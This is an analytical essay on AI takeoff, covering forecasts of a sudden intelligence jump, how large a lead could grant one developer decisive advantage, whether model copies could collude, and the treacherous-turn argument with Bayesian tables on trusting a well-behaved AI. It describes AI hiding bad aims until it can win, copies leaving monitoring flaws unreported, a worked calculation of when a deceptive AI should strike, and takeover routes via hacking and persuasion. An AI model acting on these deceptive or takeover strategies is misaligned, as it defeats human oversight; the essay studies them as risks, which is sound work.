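Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people used it to learn farming, science and rocket building, none of which helped anyone survive on the African savannah. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

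Byrnes expects the new design to need surprisingly little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and could train it from scratch. That would be less than a thousandth of the computing power developers were using to train language models in 2022. He thinks training might take a couple of weeks with ten high-end AI chips.

The jump would be sudden because of how such an AI learns. Even an early language model is useful because it imitates human text, but a brain-like AI would start out knowing almost nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did, and would seem like a toy until it could learn language and do real intellectual work. By then its developers would have solved nearly all the difficult problems, so they could make it larger and faster and run more copies of it with little further research. Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant"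 to superintelligent would take between zero and two years.

The most detailed objection is the first comment under his essay. The commenter expects someone to have an inefficient version of the new design before anyone has an efficient one. A company with a huge data centre could run that version more than a year before a superintelligence could fit on a gaming card, and use it to automate much of AI research. Developers would also combine the new design with language models and train it on human text to get results sooner. Both the early version and these shortcuts would make the change more gradual. The commenter adds that modern language models took many years to develop, even though a short guide is enough to explain their core.

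Byrnes answers that the new design will not stay at the impressive stage for long unless something holds it back, and he can't see what would. The commenter suggests that inefficiency could, since the first useful version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and researchers might take years to close the gap. This seems more likely than Byrnes allows, because AI researchers have rarely found the efficient version of a method first. But large data centres already exist, so a company could make up for a good deal of inefficiency on the day it discovered the design, which would restore some of the suddenness.

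*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes his hardware estimate. It argues that a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours because they have already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, roads and other people. On this view, the millions of miles that self-driving cars need don't justify the common inference that the brain must use a far better algorithm. In one experiment, researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. The time people needed to finish it rose from under two minutes to over 20.

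The brain's size may also help it learn from little data. It has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of adjustable values in one of the largest AI models, and larger networks generally need fewer examples. The essay concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times what the best gaming card can provide. Cannell similarly estimates that a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 graphics processors just for memory.

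Byrnes replied in the comments that his estimate rests mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, not on how few examples it needs. He added that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of exploring virtual worlds. People who are blind and deaf from an early age become just as intelligent as others, although sight and hearing supply nearly all of the brain's sensory data. These are good reasons to think that current methods lack something, but they don't show that the missing part would run on a gaming card.

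The dispute over hardware affects who could cause FOOM more than whether it is possible. The largest AI companies have far more than 1,000 times the computing power of a gaming card, so a sudden jump on existing hardware could happen under either estimate. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could cause one, too many for any government to watch, whereas under his critics' estimate it would take a large and visible cluster.

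### What language models add

Language models support one part of Byrnes's case. Hanson expected broad ability to require many specialised parts, but models with one general design, trained mostly to predict text, have learned to translate, program and prove theorems. This makes it more plausible that a fairly simple algorithm could learn almost anything.

The history of language models gives less support to the idea of a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, dates from 2017, and its successors took years of work and vastly larger computers to reach their present level. Much of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from changes that help more as the computer gets bigger. These changes would have brought only a modest improvement on a small machine, and the large benefit appeared gradually as companies built bigger ones.

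Byrnes disputes that this would happen again. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he says he thinks the efficiency gains come largely from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that a brain-like AI would need much less of both. He may be right, but then the best-documented case of a new AI design is no evidence for his forecast. His remaining evidence is the brain and a short list of inventions that could have come earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake.

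Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, and play no special part in finding the next design. But a Claude model has since found, with no human input, the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

If AI can make a discovery like that, it may well help find a better learning algorithm. The models in Epoch AI's test couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent human one, so they probably can't do this yet. Once they can, a new design could come out of the research loop that companies already measure, and those measurements might give some warning. But a small group could still find the design first without much help from AI, and according to Byrnes, the early versions would look too unimpressive for anyone else to notice.

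## Whether one system could outrun all the others

A small group that found a better design first would have a head start, but not control over everyone else. If ten companies each had an AI whose ability doubled every month, progress would be faster than ever before, yet none of the ten could overrule the other nine. To become a singleton, one system would have to keep its gains to itself and be able to use them against everyone else.

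### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a technological or other superiority large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. The holder could be an AI, a company or a government. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that having this advantage depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

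An AI project needs three things to gain one:

1. a lead in ability over every rival
2. gains that don't leak, so that the lead lasts
3. a way to turn ability into power before others respond.

Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, argued over historical examples. One suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others objected that the Spanish also brought diseases and had many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

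Another example was the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. This monopoly lasted only four years, and spies helped to end it. One reader thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another doubted that a few bombs would have been enough, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion. KatjaGrace said that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that any small group involved would have struggled to take over alone.

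### How much a three-month lead is worth

If two developers improve at the same steady rate, the leader's ability is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times the follower's. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as capable as the follower. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would span six and a half doublings and make the leader about 90 times as capable.

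"Ability" here is an index, not a measure of power. If the leader's model had a time horizon of 27 hours, the follower's might be 15 hours at a factor of 1.8, or 18 minutes at a factor of 90. Having 90 times the time horizon doesn't mean having 90 times the money, soldiers or votes. The difference could matter enormously if only the leader's model can handle a task as long as designing a new weapon, and very little if the follower's model can already do everything needed for a good defence.

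A leader's advantage in ability can also grow while its lead in time stays the same. The table compares a leader with an otherwise identical rival that is three months behind. Both grow according to the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with k = 1 per year, and each figure is the leader's ability divided by the rival's.

| Time since the leader started | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
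| 4 years | 1.15 | 1.28 | 3.1 |
| 4.9 years | 1.14 | 1.28 | 525 |

KatjaGrace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when investors, who also reinvest their gains, see steady growth. The middle column may show part of the answer. If everyone earns the same percentage return, reinvesting doesn't change who is ahead or by what ratio. The leader pulls away only if being ahead also gives it a higher percentage growth rate than the others, as in the last column.

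It is very unclear how large a lead would be decisive. One estimate in the reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, matching the output of a $10 trillion budget, to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that this would still be a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

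AI companies now start from a much larger base. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, nearly $40 billion a year, it would need about a 250-fold gain to reach $10 trillion. A 90-fold lead would fall short, and only part of that lead would turn into output.

A commenter objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy, since overpowering the world's armies might be enough. Christiano also described a way for a small company to become dominant without producing much more. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely because it would have to take other people by surprise.

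### The cases for and against a lone winner

The first argument that one system could outrun all the others is that AI can be copied. A company that trains an AI that is an excellent researcher can run copies of it on all its chips the same day, which it can't do with an excellent person it hires. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky added that any number of developers can use a good design, but only one can control a given computer. An AI that took over the world's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

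Secrecy would help a company preserve its lead. The company could use its best model only for its own research and leave rivals to copy an older one. AI companies may already hold back important results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he is "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that they have unpublished discoveries about breaking encryption, though he is much less sure what the discoveries are.

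The leader could also reinvest its gains. The report *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether this could compound an initial lead in AI until followers can no longer restore the balance. So far, the effect of spending alone is moderate. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two companies started level and kept up those rates, one would be spending about 2.4 times as much as the other after three years. That would give it a large commercial advantage but not control of the world.

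Hanson argues against a lone winner because he thinks progress comes from thousands of small insights, none of which decides the contest. He says a lone winner is more likely when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely when information leaks or when firms share technical standards or rely on each other's products. For example, if one company has the best programming model and another has the best robot controller, both gain by trading, and neither gets far ahead.

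The form of life that won on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but the first farmers and the first industrial firms did not wipe out their competitors. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily by the time farming and industry began.

Yudkowsky accepted everything on Hanson's list but added that competitors differ in how quickly they can use what they produce to make their next improvement. He thought this was why human brains took over while Engelbart's team did not. He also expected AI projects to share less than scientists do. Engelbart had little reason to keep the mouse from his colleagues, but AI projects have a strong reason for secrecy if they want different futures and expect the winner to take everything.

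Today's AI fits Hanson's conditions fairly well. Most leading models share a basic design, run on similar chips and learn from much of the same text, so one company's idea usually works in another's system. A new brain-like design of the kind Byrnes expects would fit Yudkowsky's picture better, because its advantage would come from a few choices that rivals hadn't made.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical comparisons to argue that one project could become dominant even if progress is continuous and spread across many projects, a situation in which others expect coalitions to restrain whoever is ahead. The argument is partly right, since a lead of the same number of months represents more technology when progress is faster, but leaks could erase that lead.

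### How quickly discoveries spread

In the autumn of 2026, rival laboratories repeatedly reached the same results at almost the same time. On 16 October, Anthropic's model found the core algorithm for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the difficulty of 3-SAT. OpenAI published its own refutation on 26 October. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a ten-day lead would amount to about 7 per cent. However, the ten days run from Anthropic's discovery to OpenAI's publication, so OpenAI may have found its proof first.

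Aaronson reports that by late November both companies had also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Other people also catch up quickly once a result is public. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared only a month after the first two.

Sometimes a rumour is enough to start a race. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had begun the work after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic employee, alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could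 publish, according to Scientific American.

Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI also said it had not accessed either mathematician's user data, though it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even if no part of the method leaked, knowing that a problem is solvable helps a rival decide where to use its computing power.

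These cases show that the leading laboratories have similar abilities in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a company can use a better training method while keeping it secret, whereas anyone who finds a mathematical proof has to show it to others to get credit.

### The gaps between developers

Broader measures also put the leading companies close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from the Arena Leaderboard, where the public votes between answers from different models. In March Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. A 22-point difference means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's 61 per cent of the time.

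Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to estimate roughly how many months one company is ahead of another. Epoch AI found that the highest score had been rising by 14 points a year. Among the models it had scored by May 2026, OpenAI's best had 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. OpenAI's lead equals two to three months of progress at that rate, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the true order could be different.

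Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long an ability stays in the hands of a few companies. Epoch AI has measured the delay several times and lists its results in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Ability compared | Date | Delay | Source |
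|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Checking furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The true delays may be longer. The essay *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model.

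How researchers measure the delay can also hide part of the gap. They usually look for the earliest closed model with the same score as the open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Similarly, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at four months or 8 points, although 8 points would take almost seven months at the usual 14 points a year.

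With a 3.6-month doubling time, a follower four to seven months behind trails the leader by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9. If the doubling time fell to two weeks and the delay stayed the same, the factor would be between about 400 and 37,000. So the small gaps of 2026 don't show that gaps would stay small during an intelligence explosion. They would stay small only if followers copied faster as the leader invented faster. With a two-week doubling time and a delay of one month, for example, the factor would be only about 4.5.

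Followers might manage this, since they could use AI to work out what the leader had done. But they also learn from the leader's products, for example by training their own models on its models' answers, and they couldn't do that with new models the leader didn't release. A leader that stopped releasing models would also lose the sales that help pay for its chips, so it would need patient investors or a government willing to fund it in secret. The gaps between leader and followers in 2026 come from a market in which companies earn money by letting people use models close to their best.

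Sharing code, science and perhaps capabilities more openly would reduce the chance of a lone winner. But Bostrom warned in a paper on openness in AI development that it could also make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months on safety tests and stay ahead, while one with a month's lead would fall behind.

### From ability to power

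Faster progress gives the leader a larger lead in ability but no more time to use it. If a rival is three months behind and keeps pace, it will reach the leader's present level in three months, whether ability doubles every two weeks or every two years. The leader will have improved too by then, but the rival may have enough ability to defend itself. The leader therefore has to stop the rival or make its progress irrelevant within those three months.

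A large lead in military technology can decide a war, but it is hard to use while it exists only as designs. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the 1991 Gulf War to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive, since Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and still lost quickly. An AI would have to make military progress 100 times as fast to fit 25 years of it into three months. Even then it would have only designs, while Iraq's opponents had finished weapons and trained crews.

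Physical experiments take up much of the available time. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI orders custom proteins with a 72-hour turnaround. If it needed 20 rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the work would take 60 days, or two-thirds of a three-month lead. Better thinking might reduce the number of rounds, and the AI could run many experiments in parallel. But building new factories would take even longer, unless the AI could use existing ones without their owners objecting.

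Breaking into computers is much faster. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulated network has no active defenders. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. An AI that could break widely used encryption might gain money and secrets without building anything. But GLM-5.3 is free to download, so it gives no single developer a lead. Defenders can also use models like it to find and fix the same weaknesses.

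Persuasion also doesn't require a factory. An AI could talk to millions of people at once, pay some of them, and offer a government or a general something they wanted. Those people would still need time to decide and act, and armies and banks have procedures that require several people to agree. These delays would slow an AI that needed broad support more than one that needed only a few well-placed helpers.

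Governments could seize the leader's computers. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate an economically dominant company's assets than that the company would steal the world's resources without serious consequences. A large data centre can't be hidden or moved, and it usually depends on outside electricity. A government might also slow the use of AI by law. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met.

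But governments can respond only if they know what is happening. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Governments could also find it hard to assess a model that a company kept for internal use. Christiano thought very fast changes in ability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Officials would find a two-month takeoff much easier to stop if they had expected it for a year than if they discovered it in its seventh week.

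Government action might produce a singleton instead of preventing one. A state that took over the leading laboratory would add an army, an intelligence service and a tax base to the laboratory's lead. It would then have many more of the advantages the United States had in 1945 than a private company could.

### Can many copies act as one?

All of this assumes that competing companies have competing AIs. If five banks, three armies and a hospital all run copies of one model, those copies may amount to a single agent, and together they might control far more than any single company does. A singleton could then arise through sales, without FOOM or a developer keeping a secret.

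Copies might coordinate without communicating. Suppose each copy wants AI systems to have more freedom and finds a flaw in its owner's monitoring software. Because the copies reason almost the same way, each can guess what the others will decide, and all of them might leave the flaw unreported.

But copies of the same program can compete with each other. When two copies of a chess program play a game, each tries to win. If a buyer and a seller use copies of one model to negotiate, and each copy tries to get the best price for its own client, the copies compete as human agents would. They have a reason to combine only if they share another goal that outweighs serving their clients. How likely that is depends on the aims that training produces, so it can't be determined by counting companies or copies.

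Copies of a model can work together when a developer organises them. KION reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. This shows how much coordinated labour one model can supply, but those agents shared a task, so it isn't evidence that copies working for rival customers would conspire.

Copies can also fail together without sharing an aim. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the computer-checked version of Anthropic's refutation, and other instances of the same models reviewed it. The Lean software checked the logic, so the theorem doesn't depend on that review. But the models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and if one copy tends to overlook a mistake, the others probably will too.

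This is a problem for proposals to have AIs watch one another. In a 2007 talk that a commenter transcribed under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested a constitution for a large community of people and AIs, in which AIs would monitor other AIs because people would be too slow. The watchers would add little protection if they were copies of the AIs they watched. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could avoid being held responsible by acting through altered copies of itself that passed for separate entities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also includes the possibility that one AI with bad aims deliberately corrupts every later AI.

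Researchers could test whether copies of a model favour one another by running several hundred negotiations between two copies, and several hundred more between one copy and another developer's model, with the same instructions and stakes. If copies made deals with each other that left both clients worse off, or hid each other's rule-breaking, competition between their owners would offer much less protection than it appears to. Finding no favouritism would be less informative, because copies that recognised the test could behave well until the stakes were real.

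## Why the possibility of FOOM feeds distrust of a well-behaved AI

An AI that behaves well only until the stakes are real has the same record as a friendly one for as long as people can still switch it off. The argument that leads from FOOM to distrust builds on this, and it comes mainly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A weak AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well until it can win.
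2. In a FOOM, an AI goes from weak to unbeatable too quickly for people to see what is happening and respond.
3. Aims that produce good behaviour at one level of ability may produce something very different at the next.
4. Nobody can correct a singleton, so people get no second try.
5. Therefore an AI's good behaviour beforehand proves little about what it will do afterwards.

The conclusion is only about evidence, so distrust still needs a separate reason to suspect bad aims.

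### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, Bostrom describes how a good record could mislead people. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at bystanders, so engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A team then develops a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The AI becomes more cooperative as its intelligence rises, so the team lets it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this change in behavior a *treacherous turn*.

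The data in this story are accurate. A smarter AI makes fewer mistakes, but it is also better at predicting what people would do if they knew its aims. While the AI is weak, both abilities make it behave better, so people can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement is concealment.

Bostrom adds that the AI need not care about its own survival. If it expects its developers to replace it with a new AI that has similar goals, it could malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. Finding and fixing the fault would then be misleading evidence.

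Hiding can be risky for an AI that does need to survive, because its developers may retrain or replace it before it can act. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* concedes that an AI that expects more powerful AIs to come later might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success. A failed attempt would alert everyone to the danger.

The prospect of a FOOM gives an AI with bad aims more reason to behave well while it waits, and leaves people less time to detect the deception. Suppose such an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it strikes now and is sure to win if it strikes later, but there is a one-in-four chance in any six months that its developers retrain or replace it. If it has to wait five years, its chance of lasting that long is only about 6 per cent, so it does better to strike now. If it expects a FOOM within a month, that chance is about 95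 per cent, so it does better to wait.

In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests looking for such turns in AIs less intelligent than people, to find out what conditions cause them and whether an AI's relationship with its creators makes a difference. These experiments would be useful, but they would mostly catch AIs that deceive badly.

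Goertzel also objects to Bostrom's description of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days: "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel points out that this assumes the AI is hostile. He is right that speed alone doesn't make an AI hostile, though it does leave people less time to find out whether the AI is.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had earlier tried to set out the whole argument himself. He had been Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. People influenced by the institute had been telling Goertzel that his own AI project could kill everyone. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and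 Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for this, so he put one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
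4. Unless it starts from an AI with a "provably Friendly" design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

FOOM can lead to distrust even if no AI ever fakes good behaviour. An AI might be entirely sincere while it is weak, but its aims might change as it rewrites itself.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he later pointed out that an AI which people design and teach is not a random mind. He thought human values were robust, because they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected the path to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on how a takeoff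 would end if the AI seemed friendly at the start.

In the full post, republished by the technology ethics institute IEET, Goertzel wanted to build early AIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and use the results to decide whether to go further. Scientists normally learn about new things this way. But anyone who believes the Scary Idea has to object that one of the toddlers might undergo a hard takeoff. Without the claim about hard takeoff, the argument gives no reason to avoid these experiments.

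Companies have since built many generations of AI that are less capable than people in important ways, and none has started an intelligence explosion. This supports Goertzel's view that weak systems are safe to study, but it doesn't test his expectation that people would have clear warning before AI reached a level where an explosion could start.

In 2016, Yudkowsky set out his version of the argument as four claims and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. The first was that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any aim. The second was that AIs with very different aims would all seek resources and hide their real thoughts until they were nearly certain of victory. The third was that AIs might gain ability very rapidly or end up far ahead of people, and the fourth was that all this made unfriendly AI a critical problem.

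Caplan agreed that AIs would hide their aims, but he rejected the claim about rapid gains because he thought Hanson had won the FOOM debate, and he wasn't worried. These views are consistent because an AI waiting for an overwhelming advantage may wait forever if no AI gets one. So for Caplan, the case for distrust depended heavily on FOOM. He also thought Yudkowsky had understated the premise his argument needed. In his view, no species is "automatically nice", including ours, so the premise should be that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice.

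### The same aim with more power

Bostrom shows how a goal can stop being safe without changing, using the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant company and earning money, and it gets better at all three. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better and more reliably. Before it thought of the electrodes, even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong, because there was no plan to hide. If it thinks of them before it is powerful enough to use them, it has a reason to hide the plan.

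Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares built much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around this change in circumstances. They call the time when an AI can't yet kill everyone or resist correction "Before", and the time when it can "After". Engineers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the example of someone who is thinking of making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

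Researchers could instead test an AI by trying to convince it that it had real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that isn't clever enough to see through the trick, and that the dangerous AI will have found or built its own weapon and will understand it in detail. They allow that researchers with a good enough theory of how AIs think might predict what an AI would do by examining its internal states. But that theory would not have been tested on an AI that had real power. If the AI had designed its own successors by then, their internals would probably differ from anything the researchers had studied.

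They compare this to trusting Newton's physics in conditions where it fails. Suppose aliens had offered Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy Earth if the delivery failed. Scientists could have pointed to Newton's enormous record of correct predictions. Only small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, would have hinted that the theory breaks down near the speed of light.

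The comparison shows that a long record can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument still needs a reason to think that gaining power is more like approaching light speed than like moving to Australia. The sponsor example gives one reason, which is that greater ability gives the AI options it never had before. But that AI had a badly chosen goal from the start, and an AI that cares about the sponsor's wishes would reject the same option.

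Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the sharp line between Before and After in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. They give Microsoft as an example of something between the two, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend a long time in this intermediate state, able to resist control in some situations but not others, while people find and fix problems. They note that this process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution.

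Some alignment researchers have become more trusting for similar reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage. His reasons are that models are expensive to build, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth so far. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also values gradual improvement, but says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

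This case for trust assumes that there will be no FOOM. Suppose people need three months to notice a dangerous tendency, understand it and correct it. If the intermediate state lasts two years, they can do this eight times. If it lasts two weeks, they can't do it once. (Yudkowsky and Soares think that slow development would very probably end in catastrophe too, for reasons that don't depend on speed.)

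### What a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a record of good behaviour should change someone's mind. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be friendly or badly disposed, and a FOOM will follow a single period of testing. A friendly AI would behave well throughout with probability 0.99, allowing for an occasional honest mistake. A badly disposed AI would do so with probability 0.95, because it is trying to look friendly. If the AI behaves well, the chance that it is friendly is

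(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51

Trust has risen from 50 to 51 per cent. The behaviour was excellent, but a badly disposed AI would have behaved almost as well.

Now suppose the AI's abilities rise slowly enough to give it ten independent occasions to reveal bad aims. On each, a badly disposed AI has a 20 per cent chance of slipping, and a friendly one has a 1 per cent chance of doing something that looks equally bad. The chance of getting through all ten without a bad sign is 0.8^10, or 11 per cent, for the badly disposed AI and 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, for the friendly one. Such a record therefore raises trust from 50 to 89 per cent.

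This depends on the slips being independent and on every badly disposed AI being equally careless. The table shows what happens without these assumptions.

| Evidence, starting from even odds | Chance of this record if badly disposed | Chance if friendly | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean test period before a FOOM | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Ten clean occasions, slips independent | 11% | 90% | 89% |
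| Ten clean occasions, but an AI that passes one passes all | 80% | 99% | 55% |
| Ten clean occasions, half of badly disposed AIs patient | 51% | 90% | 64% |
| Ten clean occasions, all badly disposed AIs patient | 90% | 90% | 50% |

A patient AI here is one that slips no more often than a friendly one. If half of all badly disposed AIs are patient, more testing soon stops helping, because a very long clean record rules out only the careless ones. Our confidence that an AI is friendly can then never rise above 67 per cent. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy also counts as patient until it thinks of doing so by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, although it isn't deceiving anyone.

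The third row of the table shows the problem with running many similar tests. A company can run a thousand in an afternoon, even during a FOOM, but if they all offer the same temptation to the same model, the company may learn little more than it would from one. A test adds most when it gives the AI a new opportunity at a new level of ability, and a FOOM leaves little time for such tests. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes goes further, predicting that the dangerous new kind of AI will probably take over before anyone, even the company that made it, has put it to use, so there would be no record to judge it by.

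If an AI's good behaviour gives no evidence about its aims, people should keep their initial opinion of the AI, which may be favourable. Someone who initially thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI is friendly should still think so after a clean test period before a FOOM. So even someone who accepts all four premises can trust a well-behaved AI if they have other grounds for confidence in its aims.

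### When a small chance is enough

Many people who worry about FOOM don't think it's likely, but they argue that even a small chance matters if it could kill everyone. If there were a 1 per cent chance of FOOM and a 50 per cent chance that it would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 40 million.

The same reasoning applies to how much evidence one should demand before trusting an AI. Suppose putting an AI in charge of an important system brings a benefit of 1 if it is friendly. If it is badly disposed, people correct it without loss unless there is a FOOM, in which case the loss is 1,000. Using the AI is worthwhile only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. The last column gives the number of independent occasions on which the AI must behave well before it is worth using, starting from even odds that it is friendly and assuming the same chances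 of a slip as before.

| Chance of a FOOM | Highest acceptable chance of bad aims | Clean occasions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 33 |
| 10% | 1% | 22 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 |

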